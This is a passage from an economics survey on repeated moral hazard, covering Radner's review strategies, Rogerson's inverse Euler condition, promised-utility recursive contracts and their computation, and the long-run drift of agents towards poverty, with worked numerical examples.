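A shorter review therefore requires less patience. With R = 36, the critical δ is about 0.994. An honest agent then expects 30 successes, with a standard deviation of 2.24, and a margin of 8 gives him the same 7.8% Chebyshev bound as before. But the margin is now more than a quarter of the expected successes, up from about a twentieth (40 out of 750). An agent who delivers exactly the quota of 22 leaves the principal with 0.251 a period, less than she would get in the one-period equilibrium. Raising the quota to 27 would leave her with 0.39, but an honest agent would then fail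 about one review in 15. If the penalty were endless, cooperation would last about 550 periods on average.

*Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a related choice in a project with a fixed end. The principal can commit to a contract and hold one review before the end, but the amount she can pay is capped. If she waits, she has better evidence but less remaining work to offer or withhold as a reward. A review very close to the start is always harmful, since it provides almost no evidence. If the cap is generous, she does best to hold no review and settle everything at the end. If it is tight, a review can induce effort that final pay alone could not. In Radner's model the game never ends, so waiting has a drawback only because the players discount the future.

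*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies a modern counterpart to the endless penalty, in games where players agree to randomise between actions in certain proportions but see only the actions that come up. In one version of the strategy, players test the record at the end of each batch of rounds and punish for ever if it looks wrong. This deters any pattern of cheating, including slacking at the end of a batch, but sets no overall limit on wrongful punishment. In the other version, players test continuously, which limits wrongful punishment over the whole game but deters only players who cheat in the same way in every round. Both versions use a relaxed notion of equilibrium that lets players disregard very unlikely histories.

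Because Radner's penalty phases end, the players lose only a limited amount when an agent who worked fails a review, and Radner doesn't have to choose between these two protections. His penalties must still be very long, because a short one would not offset what the agent gains from a long idle spell.

### Coasting and giving up

In every period of a review, the agent weighs the cost of effort against how much one more success would improve his prospects. In the running example, his best effort equals that improvement, measured in today's utility, up to a maximum of 1. The improvement is large when he is near the borderline late in the review and zero once the outcome is settled.

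With R = 900, the agent passes the review at his 710th success or fails it at his 191st failure, whichever comes first. He then stops working, because his effort can no longer change the result. If he has been working, and so succeeding with probability 5/6 each period, he typically reaches the 710th success after 852 periods, and the principal pays 17 in wages over the last 48 periods for no work.

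Radner acknowledges both problems and concludes that his equilibria do not appear to be the best available at any given δ. He suggests a fix for each problem.

To keep a successful agent working, the principal could give him a share of the proceeds from every success beyond the quota. If she pays him 0.45 on top of his wage for each extra success in the example, his best effort is √0.81 − √0.36 = 0.3. She keeps 0.55 of each success, which earns her 0.165 a period more than if he idled. His effort is much lower than the target of 5/6 because the bonus again puts risk on him. The bonus also gives him a reason to reach the quota sooner.

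The penalty phase could last longer the further the agent falls short of the quota. An unlucky agent would then have a reason to keep working even after the quota is out of reach, because each success would shorten the penalty. Each period of penalty lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.086, and his marginal cost of effort at the target of 5/6 is 0.833. Each missing success would therefore have to add roughly ten periods to the penalty to keep a very patient agent working at the target.

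Radner did not know whether these changes would make the scheme the best possible. Maskin's scheme reaches near-efficiency without a quota. It raises or lowers the agent's prospects slightly after every result, so the agent has a reason to work in every period.

Idleness after a good record can even help the principal. Cetemen and colleagues find that when the cap on pay is tight enough, the principal should respond to an exceptional score by paying the maximum at once and releasing the agent from the rest of the work, since she can still reward him with leisure when she can't pay him more. Radner's agent also rests after a good run, but the principal in his model gets no comparable benefit from deciding when the rest begins.

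### Would the players carry out their threats?

A penalty phase hurts both players, but neither can gain by backing out alone. This is because they play the one-period equilibrium throughout the phase, and the phase would not end sooner if the agent worked harder or the principal offered better terms.

The usual formal test of credibility is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point at which both players know everything that has happened. This game has almost no such points, because the principal never learns how hard the agent has worked. Radner therefore uses sequential equilibrium, a concept from David Kreps and Robert Wilson that requires each player's strategy to be optimal at every point, given reasonable beliefs about what that player has not seen. He reports that his review strategies meet this requirement.

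The principal may believe that a failed review was mostly bad luck and still carry out the penalty, because she expects the agent to do the same. However, the test considers only what each player would do alone. If they could meet after a failed review and agree to drop the penalty, both would gain, and an agent who expected such a meeting would have less reason to work.

### Other results and other agents

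Radner extends the construction from two outcomes to any bounded range of outcomes, to risk-averse principals, and to agents who learn something about current conditions before they act. The last extension matters because people often hire an agent for what he knows. In the general version, the principal adds up her own payoffs during the review instead of counting successes. The proof requires luck to be independent from one period to the next.

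Reviews alone are not enough when there are several agents. Chandrasekher (2015), in *Unraveling in a repeated moral hazard model with multiple agents*, traces the idea of statistical testing in contracts back to Radner and considers a team whose members can see one another's effort while the principal sees only their joint output. Teammates may play any of several equilibria, some of which may be bad for the principal. They can also take turns doing the hard work across reviews, whereas Radner's single agent loses nothing by treating every review alike.

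Chandrasekher therefore combines reviews with workers' reports to the principal on how hard their colleagues worked. The reports could be false, but once the workers know that they will fail the review, the collusion unravels backward from its last period. His reviews grow longer over time and do not depend on δ. Radner's reviews have a constant length, and getting closer to efficiency requires longer reviews. Radner also uses reviews of increasing length when players do not discount the future.

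### From reviews to telephone prices

Most employers who are unhappy with a manager replace him. Radner's 1989 survey describes review strategies in which the owner replaces a manager who fails a review, along with what he calls bankruptcy strategies. Under a bankruptcy strategy, the manager starts with a notional cash reserve. Each period the owner adds what the business earns and deducts the wage and a required return, and she replaces him when the reserve runs out. She therefore checks his record every period, and an early success still protects him years later. If she can commit to the rule, both methods come close to efficiency when the players are patient and the manager's potential tenure is long.

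Managers also coast when the future is discounted, but in a different way. In a continuous-time version by Dutta and Radner, the manager can choose between a productive action and one that he prefers. He takes the productive action only while the reserve is below a critical level, which is higher if he is more patient. An owner who sees a large reserve can expect him to coast for a while and may want to replace him at once. But finding and training a successor is costly, and candidates may be wary of an owner who has broken her word.

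Linhart, Radner and Sinden (1991), in *A Sequential Mechanism for Direct Price Regulation*, applied the bankruptcy strategy to public utilities. Regulators had traditionally set a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a permitted return on capital. If they did this exactly and continuously, the firm would have no reason to cut costs, because any saving would go to its customers. In practice the firm kept its savings until the next price review, which gave it some incentive to cut costs. But high inflation led firms to ask for reviews more often. Between 1955 and 1981, price orders for the Bell telephone companies closely followed the rate of inflation.

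In the proposed scheme, the regulator is the principal and the firm's manager is the agent. The regulator orders the firm to cut prices by a fixed percentage each year after inflation. The manager must meet demand at those prices and pay all costs, including the cost of capital. Any profit or loss goes into the firm's cash reserve. If the reserve falls below zero, the owners dismiss the manager. Prices then follow a different rule for a fixed recovery phase until the reserve is back at its starting level, and a new manager takes over.

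The regulator does not need to know how hard the manager tries or what the firm's costs are. As the manager becomes more patient, he takes more care to keep his job, and the expected time to a crisis grows without limit. Recovery phases then take up a negligible share of the time, and the long-run fall in prices approaches the target, provided the target is below the rate of productivity growth that the manager can achieve on average. The analysis also extends beyond repeated games, because a firm's prices and productivity change over time and each manager inherits a somewhat different situation from the last.

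Linhart and colleagues do not resolve the regulator's own temptation. A manager who does well builds up a large reserve, which a regulator under political pressure may want to give to customers. Radner's agent could threaten to stop cooperating for M′ periods, but their model gives the manager no such deterrent. They also do not estimate how much customers would gain, and as researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, they came from the regulated industry.

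By the time of the 1989 survey and its 1991 revision, British and American regulators had begun to replace the older method with price caps in telecommunications. Michigan had already tried a similar rule for three years. It required Michigan Bell to lower its inflation-adjusted prices by a fixed percentage each year, initially 4%, subject to a ceiling on its rate of return. Linhart and colleagues suspect that the state commission set the target higher than the company could achieve.

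## Why the best contract remembers past results

Radner's principal discards the agent's record after every review. A principal who can commit to a long-term contract does better by letting past results affect later pay. Economists say that such a contract has memory. Lambert (1983), in *Long-Term Contracts and Moral Hazard*, found that the agent's pay depends on past as well as current performance, even when only the contract connects one period with the next. Rogerson (1985), in *Repeated Moral Hazard*, derived an exact condition linking wages in successive periods, which also holds in most later models of long-term incentives.

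### Two periods, one contract

At the start, the principal commits to a first wage w₁, which depends on the first result, and a second wage w₂, which may depend on both results. The subscripts now number the periods. The participation constraint applies to the whole contract. The agent sees the first result and receives the first wage before he chooses his second effort.

The agent's payoff is u(w₁) + u(w₂) minus the cost of his effort in each period, where u(w) is his utility from a wage w, which Radner wrote as P(w). His marginal utility u′(w), the value to him of a little more money, falls as the wage rises. The principal is again risk-neutral, and neither discounts the second period.

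Each period's effort affects only that period's result, and luck is independent across periods, so the second result gives no information about the first effort. The agent can't borrow or save, so he spends each wage in the period he receives it.

### Moving utility between the periods

Suppose the principal has found the cheapest contract that produces the efforts she wants. In *Module 9*, a set of lecture notes, Georgiadis derives Rogerson's condition by changing the wages this contract pays after one particular first result, such as a success. The principal lowers the agent's utility from the first wage by a small amount ε and raises his utility from the second wage by ε, whatever the second result.

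This gives the agent no reason to change his behaviour. Success in the first period still brings him the same total utility, so he works as hard in that period as before. In the second period he gets the extra ε whether he succeeds or fails, so he gains as much from succeeding as before. He is also just as willing to sign the contract.

The principal's costs may change, however. An extra unit of money gives the agent u′(w) units of utility, so raising his utility by one unit costs her 1/u′(w). She saves ε/u′(w₁) in the first period and pays more in the second, by ε times the expected value of 1/u′(w₂). If the saving were larger than the extra cost, the original contract would not have been the cheapest. If it were smaller, she could gain by moving utility the other way. The two must therefore be equal:

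1/u′(w₁) = E[1/u′(w₂) | first result].

The right-hand side is an average over the second results, given the first.

The argument works only if wages can move in both directions, so it can fail when a wage is already at its legal minimum. The other simplifications are not necessary. The MIT lecture notes *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* show that if the agent weights the second period by β and each unit of money invested returns R, the right-hand side is divided by βR. For a risk-averse principal, another set of MIT notes, *Dynamic Moral Hazard*, multiplies each 1/u′ by her marginal utility of money.

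Radner's review strategy violates the condition. In the running example, the agent's utility from a wage is √w, so an extra unit of utility costs the principal 2√w. An agent who fails his review is paid 0.36 in the review's last period, when that cost is 1.2. In the first period of the penalty phase, it averages 0.67. The principal could save money by cutting the review's last wage and paying him slightly more in the next period, with no effect on his effort. But he would have to trust her to pay the extra, and Radner's principal can't commit to doing so.

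### A worked example

Let u(w) = 2√w. Then 1/u′(w) = √w, and the condition requires √w₁ to equal the average of √w₂. Working lowers the agent's utility by 0.3 and raises his chance of success from one-quarter to one-half. He could get a total utility of 3.6 elsewhere, and the principal wants him to work in both periods.

In the second period, work raises his chance of success by a quarter, so he works only if success is worth at least 1.2 more to him than failure. This means √w₂ must be at least 0.6 higher after a success. A first success must also be worth 1.2 more than a first failure, but the principal can split this reward between the two periods' wages. The cheapest split gives him 0.6 in each period, which requires √w to differ by only 0.3 in each.

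| First result | First wage | Second wage after success | Second wage after failure | Average second wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.44 | 2.25 | 0.81 | 1.53 |
| Failure | 0.81 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

After a first success, √w is 1.2 and then either 1.5 or 0.9. After a first failure, it is 0.9 and then either 1.2 or 0.6.

The principal could instead use the best one-period scheme twice, with √w equal to 1.35 after each success and 0.75 after each failure. The agent would be equally well off, but she would pay an expected total of 2.385 over the two periods instead of 2.34. If she could see his effort, she would pay 2.205. Memory therefore reduces the extra cost of hidden effort by a quarter, from 0.18 to 0.135. The cost of a risk here grows with the square of its size, so splitting one risk into two of half the size halves the cost.

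This principal uses the first result only to spread the agent's reward over time, whereas Radner's principal uses the record to judge whether the agent has worked.

### Why the first result affects both wages

Suppose the second wage depended only on the second result. The agent would then face the same second-period scheme and make the same effort after every first result, so the expected value of 1/u′(w₂) would also be the same. By Rogerson's condition, the first wage would then be the same after every first result. Neither wage would depend on the first result, so the agent would have no reason to work in the first period. Any optimal contract that gets him to work in that period must therefore have memory.

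The condition also rules out paying the whole bonus for a first-period success at once, because a success that raises w₁ must also raise the expected value of 1/u′(w₂).

The best contract remembers past results because effort is hidden. *Inequality aversion in long-term contracts* (Cato and Ebina, 2014) studies an agent who also dislikes any gap between his income and the principal's. His second wage depends only on the second result if the principal can write effort into the contract, but on both results if she can't. *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory: A laboratory experiment* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2012) provides some evidence that real people can use such contracts. It found that principals can benefit from offering them even when the two periods are otherwise unrelated.

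### Why the agent would like to save

Someone who could save freely would save until an extra dollar was worth as much to him today as he expected it to be worth tomorrow, so that u′(w₁) = E[u′(w₂)]. Economists call this the Euler equation, and Rogerson's condition the inverse Euler equation because it uses the reciprocals of these marginal utilities. The two equations conflict whenever the second wage is uncertain.

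By Jensen's inequality, the average of the reciprocals of several positive numbers is larger than the reciprocal of their average, unless the numbers are all equal. It follows that

1/u′(w₁) = E[1/u′(w₂)] > 1/E[u′(w₂)], and therefore u′(w₁) < E[u′(w₂)].

The inequality is strict because the second wage has to vary to make the agent work then. Money is therefore worth less to him now than he expects it to be worth later, so he would like to save some of it.

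In the example, the agent's marginal utility after a first success is 1/1.2, or 0.83. In the second period it will be either 1/1.5 or 1/0.9, which average 0.89. He would like to save even though his wage will rise on average from 1.44 to 1.53, because bad luck would reduce it to 0.81. If he intended to keep working, he would save about 0.08.

Georgiadis describes the contract as front-loading the agent's consumption, which refers to marginal utility and does not mean that the wage falls. The principal wants the agent to have little wealth in the second period so that money still motivates him. With 0.08 in savings, a second success would be worth only 1.17 more to him than a failure, less than the 1.2 needed to make him work. An agent who plans to idle has even more reason to save, because he is more likely to fail and his expected marginal utility in the second period is therefore 1.00.

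Dilmé and Garrett point out that an agent under Rogerson's contract would gain by saving in secret, so the principal needs a different contract if she can't prevent this. If she could tax his savings, a 6.25% tax on the amount saved would be just enough to remove the temptation for an agent who intended to work. The same inverse condition appears in models of optimal taxation in which people differ in productivity and the government can't observe those differences.

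### Whether wages rise over time

The condition keeps the average of 1/u′ constant, but the average wage can still rise or fall. Three utility functions give three different patterns. In each case the two possible second wages are equally likely.

| Utility u(w) | 1/u′(w) | First wage | Possible second wages | Average second wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√w | √w | 1.44 | 2.25 or 0.81 | 1.53 |
| ln w | w | 1.44 | 1.92 or 0.96 | 1.44 |
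| −1/w | w² | 1.42 | 1.80 or 0.90 | 1.35 |

If 1/u′ is concave, like √w, its average over uncertain wages is lower than its value at the average wage. The average second wage must then be higher than the first for the average of 1/u′(w₂) to equal 1/u′(w₁). If 1/u′ is convex, like w², the inequality reverses and the wage falls on average. With log utility, 1/u′ is the wage itself, so the expected second wage equals the first.

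The agent wants to save in all three cases. With log utility, for example, his marginal utility is 0.69 in the first period and 0.78 on average in the second.

Rising pay therefore can't confirm or refute the theory unless one also knows how the agent's marginal utility changes with his wage.

### Less work as a reward

The principal can also reward a first success by asking for less effort in the second period. In the example, excusing the agent from work would give him 0.3 of the 1.2 that a first success must be worth to him. She would have to weigh this against the lower chance of a second success.

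In a 1984 follow-up to his article, Lambert argued that effort should fall after a good first result, which would tend to even out a firm's earnings. Hemmer (2020), in *Income Smoothing as Rational Equilibrium Behavior?*, claimed that this argument contained an error. In a 2017 draft, he traced the error to a term missing from Lambert's condition for second-period effort. He also argued that, with u(w) = 2√w, an agent costs no more to motivate after the first result has made him richer. In his view, effort still falls on average after a good result, but only because letting the agent rest is a cheap way to reward first-period effort.

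Lambert (2020) confirmed his original results in a reply to *Income Smoothing as Rational Equilibrium Behavior?*. The algebra supports him on the missing term. With wages held fixed, the term is a multiple of the agent's net gain from slightly more effort in the second period, which is zero at the effort the agent chooses. For u(w) = 2√w, the two economists agree that effort falls on average after a good result but disagree about why.

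Effort can also be higher after a success than after a failure. Ohlendorf and Schmitz (2012), in *Repeated moral hazard and contracts with memory: The case of risk-neutrality*, studied an agent who doesn't mind risk but has too little money to pay penalties. If a bonus is large enough to make such an agent work, it more than compensates him for the effort. The principal can therefore reward a first success with the chance to earn a larger bonus in the second period, which makes the agent work harder in that period. Their contract depends on past results even though the agent has no need for insurance.

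### When money and effort are not separate

Rogerson's argument assumes that the agent values money equally whether he has worked or idled. If hard work left him less able to enjoy his pay, higher second-period wages would be worth less to him when he worked than when he idled. The principal could then not move utility between periods without affecting his effort.

Hemmer's draft considers an agent who cares only about his total pay minus the cost of his total effort, measured in money, and whose aversion to risk does not depend on his wealth. The timing of pay doesn't matter to this agent, so he has no wish to save. Splitting a bonus between two periods doesn't reduce his risk, because his total pay still varies by the same amount. The principal also has no reason to change the second-period incentives after seeing the first result. She can offer a separate bonus for each result, and a contract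 with memory no longer has an advantage.

### When effort has lasting effects

A worker who trains hard this year may also be more productive next year. Mukoyama and Şahin (2004), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Persistence*, extended the two-period model to allow for this by making the chance of a second success depend on the agent's effort in both periods.

Rogerson's condition still holds, because the principal can move ε of utility between the periods after a given first result without changing the agent's total utility from any combination of efforts. But the proof that the contract has memory no longer works, because the agent may now exert effort in the first period even if neither wage depends on the first result.

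Suppose a trainee who works in both periods has an 80% chance of success in the second. That chance falls to 60% if he idles only in the second period, 50% if he idles only in the first, and 30% if he idles in both. The principal pays a bonus for success in the second period that is just large enough to make him work in that period. Idling in the first period would reduce his chance of earning the bonus by 30 percentage points, compared with 20 for idling in the second, so he works in the first period too. The principal can therefore ignore the first result and spare the trainee the risk of a variable first wage.

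Mukoyama and Şahin prove exactly when this happens. Write p_HL for the chance of a second success after high effort in the first period and low effort in the second, and similarly for the other combinations. If both players discount the second period by β, the principal fully insures the agent against the first result if and only if

β(p_HH − p_LH) ≥ p_HH − p_HL and β(p_HL − p_LL) ≥ p_HH − p_HL.

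The first effort must therefore matter more for the second result than the second effort does, even after discounting. This demanding requirement never holds in their basic model of training, where skill fades over time and both efforts add to it in the same way. It can hold if time spent training reduces current output, or if people learn a lot by doing the job. When persistence is weaker, the contract still has memory, but in their numerical examples pay depends less on the first result.

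They apply a three-period version to unemployment insurance, where the government can't see how hard people look for work. In earlier models, benefits fell steadily over a spell of unemployment. If past searching has a strong enough effect on the chance of finding a job later, benefits should instead stay level for two periods and then drop sharply, much as American benefits stop after a fixed time.

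Mukoyama and Şahin also cite evidence that chief executives' pay becomes more sensitive to performance as they approach retirement. This fits their model, but it does not show that effort has lasting effects. The same pattern arises when effort affects only its own period, because the principal has fewer periods over which to spread a reward towards the end of a contract. In the worked example above, the second result changes √w₂ by twice as much as the first result changes √w₁.

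Hopenhayn and Jarque (2007), in *Moral Hazard and Persistence*, studied the extreme case in which the agent makes a single effort at the start that affects every later result. Rogerson's condition still holds, and the agent still wants to save. Pay depends on the likelihood ratio, as in Holmström's one-period scheme, but the ratio now covers all the results so far. If luck is independent across periods, longer records give better evidence of effort, so pay varies more as time passes. The longer the agent's effort affects results, the less it costs to motivate him. If the effect never ends and the principal can impose unlimited punishments, the cost comes arbitrarily close to what she would pay if she could see his effort.

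When the agent exerts effort repeatedly rather than once, and its effects last, he can work harder now and coast later, which complicates the problem. Jarque (2008), in *Repeated Moral Hazard with Effort Persistence*, found a case in which this complication disappears. Each result depends on a running total of current and past efforts, in which the weight on each effort shrinks at a constant rate, and the agent's cost is proportional to his effort. Suppose half of the total carries over to the next period and the discount factor β is 0.9. Raising today's total by one unit takes one unit of effort now but saves half a unit next period, so the net cost is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 units. The principal can treat the running total as a fresh effort with this lower cost. This reduces the problem to the standard one without persistence, so the best contract has the same properties, including memory.

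## Promised utility as a summary of the past

The two-period contract in Rogerson's setting, with two possible results per period, specifies six wages, two for the first period and four for the second. A thirty-period contract would specify more than two billion, and an endless one infinitely many. Rogerson's condition links the wages in neighbouring periods, but the principal still has to find them all. In 1987 Spear and Srivastava showed that she can design an endless contract one period at a time if she keeps track of a single number, the agent's promised utility.

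Promised utility is what the agent is still owed, net of the cost of his future effort. It is a discounted total, unlike the normalised payoffs in Radner's model. In the earlier two-period example, he is owed 2.1 if he succeeds in the first period and 1.5 if he fails.

### Why one number is enough

Suppose two histories leave the agent owed the same utility, but the principal earns more from the rest of the contract after one of them. She can then use the more profitable continuation after both. The agent's earlier efforts don't change, because they depended only on how much utility each result would bring him, which is the same as before. He is also willing to make the efforts the new continuation requires, because he was willing to make them after the other history. The principal therefore never needs to treat the two histories differently.

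This argument assumes that the agent faces the same situation after both histories. Effort must affect only the current result, luck must be independent across periods, and the agent must have no hidden savings. Sannikov (2008), in *A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem*, notes that an agent who can save in secret also cares about how the value of the remaining contract would change with his savings. A single promise doesn't record this. If the agent has several possible hidden conditions, the principal needs a separate promise for each. Savings can take any value, so she would need infinitely many. Renner and Schmedders (2020), in *Discrete-time dynamic principal–agent models*, knew of no reliable way to solve problems of this kind that have no final period and continuous choices.

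### One period at a time

Let V(U) be the highest expected profit that the principal can make while delivering a promised utility of U. She chooses an effort a for the agent and, for each possible output y, a wage w_y and a new promise U_y. Her problem is

V(U) = max E[y − w_y + δV(U_y) | a],

subject to two constraints. The promise-keeping constraint requires today's utility and the new promises to deliver exactly what she owed:

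E[u(w_y) + δU_y | a] − Q(a) = U.

The incentive constraint now counts the new promises as well as the wages. For any other effort â,

E[u(w_y) + δU_y | a] − Q(a) ≥ E[u(w_y) + δU_y | â] − Q(â).

The principal must also be able to keep each new promise. If wages have a minimum and a maximum, for example, she can't push the agent's utility below what he would get by idling forever on the minimum wage.

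The equation is recursive because V appears on both sides. Tomorrow the principal will face the same problem, with the promised utility U_y in place of U. At the start, she picks the most profitable promise that is at least as good as the agent's alternatives.

### Why no other contract does better

The recursive problem is limited to contracts in which the past affects the terms only through a single number, the agent's promised utility. This raises the question of whether the principal could gain from a contract whose terms also depend on the date or on the exact order of successes.

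For any contract that the agent is willing to follow, let U(h) be the utility he expects after history h, and P(h) the profit the principal expects. The wages, effort and promises that come next satisfy the promise-keeping constraint by the definition of U(h). They also satisfy the incentive constraint, because slacking for one period is among the deviations that the contract already deters.

Now let D be the most by which any such contract can beat V after any history. If wages and outputs are bounded, D is finite. From the next period on, the principal's profit is at most V(U_y) + D, so

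P(h) ≤ E[y − w_y + δV(U_y) | a] + δD ≤ V(U(h)) + δD.

Therefore, no contract can beat V by more than δD. D is the most by which a contract can beat V, so D ≤ δD. Since δ is less than 1, D can't be positive.

The principal can turn the recursive solution into a contract. She starts at the initial promise, and in each period she observes the output, pays the wage the solution sets for that output and moves to the corresponding new promise. After T periods, she still owes the agent a bounded promise discounted by δᵀ. This goes to zero as T grows, so the agent receives what she first promised.

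The agent can't gain from a long plan of slacking either. If he plans to slack in a finite number of periods, he will work as agreed after the last of these periods, so the incentive constraint guarantees that he would do at least as well by working in that period too. The same argument then applies to the previous period of planned slacking, and so on back to the first. Because of discounting, a plan to slack forever gains almost nothing over a plan that stops after a very long time.

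To find V, the principal can put any guess for it on the right-hand side of the equation, solve the one-period problem for each promise, and use the result as her next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the results differ by at most δd, so repeating the step leads to the same V from any starting point. At δ = 0.9, about 22 rounds cut the error by a factor of ten. Renner and Schmedders proved that this works whenever payoffs are continuous and choices are bounded. They also showed that the 1987 version had a redundant constraint, which involved the unknown rule for future promises and made computation very difficult.

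### A worked example

Suppose the agent either works, with disutility c, or idles. Good output has probability π₁ if he works and π₀ if he idles, and Δ = π₁ − π₀. The principal always wants him to work. Georgiadis sets this case as an exercise, with u(w) = (1/r)ln(1 + rw), where a higher r makes the agent more risk-averse.

Write u_H and u_L for the agent's utility from his wage after good and bad output, and U_H and U_L for the new promises. Work raises the chance of good output by Δ, so he works if good output is worth at least c/Δ more to him than bad. The principal gives him no more than that, because extra risk costs her money:

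(u_H − u_L) + δ(U_H − U_L) = c/Δ.

She still has to divide this reward between pay now and promises for later. As in Rogerson's two-period contract, after each result one more unit of utility must cost her the same whether she provides it through the current wage or the promise. A unit provided through the wage costs 1/u′(w), which for this utility function is 1 + rw, or e^(ru), and a unit provided through the promise costs −V′(U).

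The form of V follows from a simple change to the contract. To raise the agent's promised utility by z, the principal can raise his utility from pay by (1 − δ)z in every period, after every result. His incentives stay the same, and 1 + rw is multiplied by e^(r(1−δ)z) throughout. V(U) must therefore be a constant minus a multiple of e^(r(1−δ)U), and the cost of a promise is proportional to e^(r(1−δ)U). Setting the two costs equal after each result gives

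u_H − u_L = (1 − δ)(U_H − U_L).

Substituting this into the incentive constraint gives a gap in promised utility of c/Δ and a gap in current utility of (1 − δ)c/Δ.

With c = 0.2, Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, the gaps are 0.5 and 0.05. Good output has to be worth 0.5 more to the agent than bad output. He gets 0.05 of this at once, and the other 0.45 is the discounted value of the better promise, so the principal defers nine tenths of the incentive. In effect, she pays the reward as an annuity. One good result raises his utility from pay by 0.05 in the current period and every later one, compared with a bad result.

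To find the wages, let r = 1, π₁ = 0.7 and π₀ = 0.3. The utility function is then ln(1 + w), which fits an agent who has his own income of 1 each period in addition to his wage. If he starts with a promise of 0, which is what he would get without the job, the first period looks like this.

| | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.243 | 0.182 |
| Utility from the wage | 0.217 | 0.167 |
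| New promised utility | 0.147 | −0.353 |

In every later period, the promise rises by 0.147 after good output and falls by 0.353 after bad output. It therefore depends on how many good and bad results have occurred, but not on their order. After 30 periods, the more than one billion possible histories lead to only 31 possible promises.

The principal pays an average of 0.2246 in the first period. If she could see effort, a fixed wage of 0.2214 would be enough. Repeating the best one-period scheme would put the whole gap of 0.5 into current pay and raise the average wage to 0.2516. Deferring rewards therefore cuts the extra cost of hidden effort from about 0.030 to 0.003 per period.

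The agent also has the same reason to work in every period, because each result changes his promised utility, however good his record already is. In Radner's scheme, by contrast, the agent can reduce his effort once he has met his quota.

### When the promise rises

In the example, the promise always rises after good output and falls after bad. Spear and Srivastava found that when output can take any value in a range, the promise rises if output is above a cutoff and falls if it is below. They assumed that higher output is always better evidence of effort, and that the agent's best choice of effort can be found by checking only small changes to it.

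Each promise then has a critical level of output. Output above this level raises the agent's promised utility, output below it lowers it, and output at this level leaves it unchanged. The critical output would be just as likely if the agent worked slightly more or slightly less, so it gives no evidence of either. If output is normally distributed around the agent's effort, for example, the critical level is the output expected from the agreed effort. Current pay also rises with output.

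Spear and Srivastava also tried to determine whether an agent who is promised more utility works harder. They concluded that he works harder if an extra unit of money is always worth less than one unit of utility to him, and less hard if it is always worth more. This can't hold in general, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Measuring both his utility and his cost of effort in units a tenth as large would make money worth ten times as many units without changing his behaviour.

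Renner and Schmedders dispute two other claims in the 1987 paper. One is that the principal's profit V always falls as the promise rises. Spear and Srivastava reasoned that if profit rose with the promise, she would simply offer the agent more. She can do this at the start of the contract, but later she must deliver exactly what she promised, because the threat of a low promise may be what made him work earlier. To hold his utility near its minimum, she has to pay him almost nothing whatever he produces, so he has little reason to work. A slightly higher promise would then make both better off.

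The other claim is that V is concave, which means each further unit of promised utility lowers the principal's payoff by at least as much as the last. The original proof shows only that V is not convex over any interval. A curve made of two concave pieces can meet this condition without being concave where the pieces join. Renner and Schmedders did not find a contract problem with a non-concave V, but some of the intermediate approximations they computed were not concave.

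If V isn't concave, the principal may gain by tossing a coin between a high promise and a low one instead of making an intermediate promise. The coin toss might give the agent the same expected utility at a lower cost to her.

### Computing the contract

Phelan and Townsend (1991), in *Computing Multi-Period, Information-Constrained Optima*, made such lotteries part of the contract. They studied an economy with a very large number of agents, in which a planner takes the place of the principal. For each promise, the planner assigns a probability to each combination of effort, output, consumption and new promise on a finite list. Profit and all the constraints are linear in these probabilities, so a computer can find the best ones by linear programming. Lotteries also guarantee that V is concave, because a planner who can keep two promises can keep any promise between them by randomising.

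The QuantEcon project's online lecture *Repeated Moral Hazard* repeats the computation with modern software. Output is 1 or 2, and the agent's four effort levels give a 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 chance of 2. With 81 consumption levels and 100 possible promises, the planner has to choose 64,800 probabilities for each current promise. The lecture reduces this number by splitting each period into two steps, one for effort and output and one for consumption and the new promise. The first step has 800 probabilities and the second has 8,100, and the program finds the contract with no final period in about ten seconds.

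With δ = 0.8, the infinite-horizon contract produces a larger surplus than the best one-period contract repeated forever, but a smaller one than if the planner could observe effort. Agents also work harder than under the repeated one-period contract, except near the lowest possible promised utility, and their consumption varies less with current output. In a simulation with δ = 0.95, four identical agents start with the same promised utility, but over 80 periods their consumption levels become very different through luck alone.

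Renner and Schmedders use a method that doesn't restrict effort to a short list. They apply it to Hopenhayn and Nicolini's well-known model of unemployment insurance, in which the government can't see how hard people look for work. Benefits fall over time, and the lowest promise is a severe threat for the distant future. Someone who reaches it gets no benefits while unemployed and pays all earnings in premiums once he finds a job. If people can leave the scheme whenever they would be better off without it, the government has to rule out such low promises, and benefits may stay level for part of the time.

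The same approach now has many uses outside employment. Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, apply it to taxation, company finance, informal insurance in villages and lending between countries.

### Drifting towards poverty

In the worked example, an agent who always works produces good output 70% of the time, but he would need about 70.5% to keep his promised utility from falling in the long run. It therefore drops by about 0.0026 per period on average, and this small drift eventually outweighs any run of good luck.

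After 10,000 periods, about 87% of such agents are owed less than they were at the start. The median agent's total income has fallen from about 1.22 to 0.09. This total is his own income of 1 plus his wage, which is now negative. The average across all agents is still 1.22 because a few have become extremely rich.

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information*, proved a general result of this kind for a related problem. Their agent has a random income that only he can see, and a single lender insures him. Under the best contract, the agent almost surely becomes poorer without limit.

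The proof also applies to the worked example. By the inverse-marginal-utility condition, the principal's cost of one more unit of promised utility is, on average, the same next period as it is today. This makes the cost a martingale, and because it can't fall below zero, a theorem about martingales implies that it must converge to a limit. The limit can't be positive, because each good result raises the cost by about 1.5% and each bad one lowers it by about 3.5%, which would keep it from settling at any positive value. The cost must therefore approach zero, which happens only if promised utility falls without bound.

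Myerson (2025), in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*, shows that the drift does not depend on the lender exploiting the agent, since it occurs even when the agent gets the best terms that a single lender could offer without making a loss. He compares this lender with a competitive market in which the agent can borrow from and save with many lenders. In his example, the agent's income is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and δ = 0.9. The middle column of the table gives the sure income that the agent would value as highly as each arrangement.

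| Arrangement | Equivalent sure income | Expected change in wealth per period |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0.760 | 0 |
| Many competing lenders | 0.975 | +0.025 |
| One lender | 0.990 | −0.011 |
| Perfect insurance | 1.000 | 0 |

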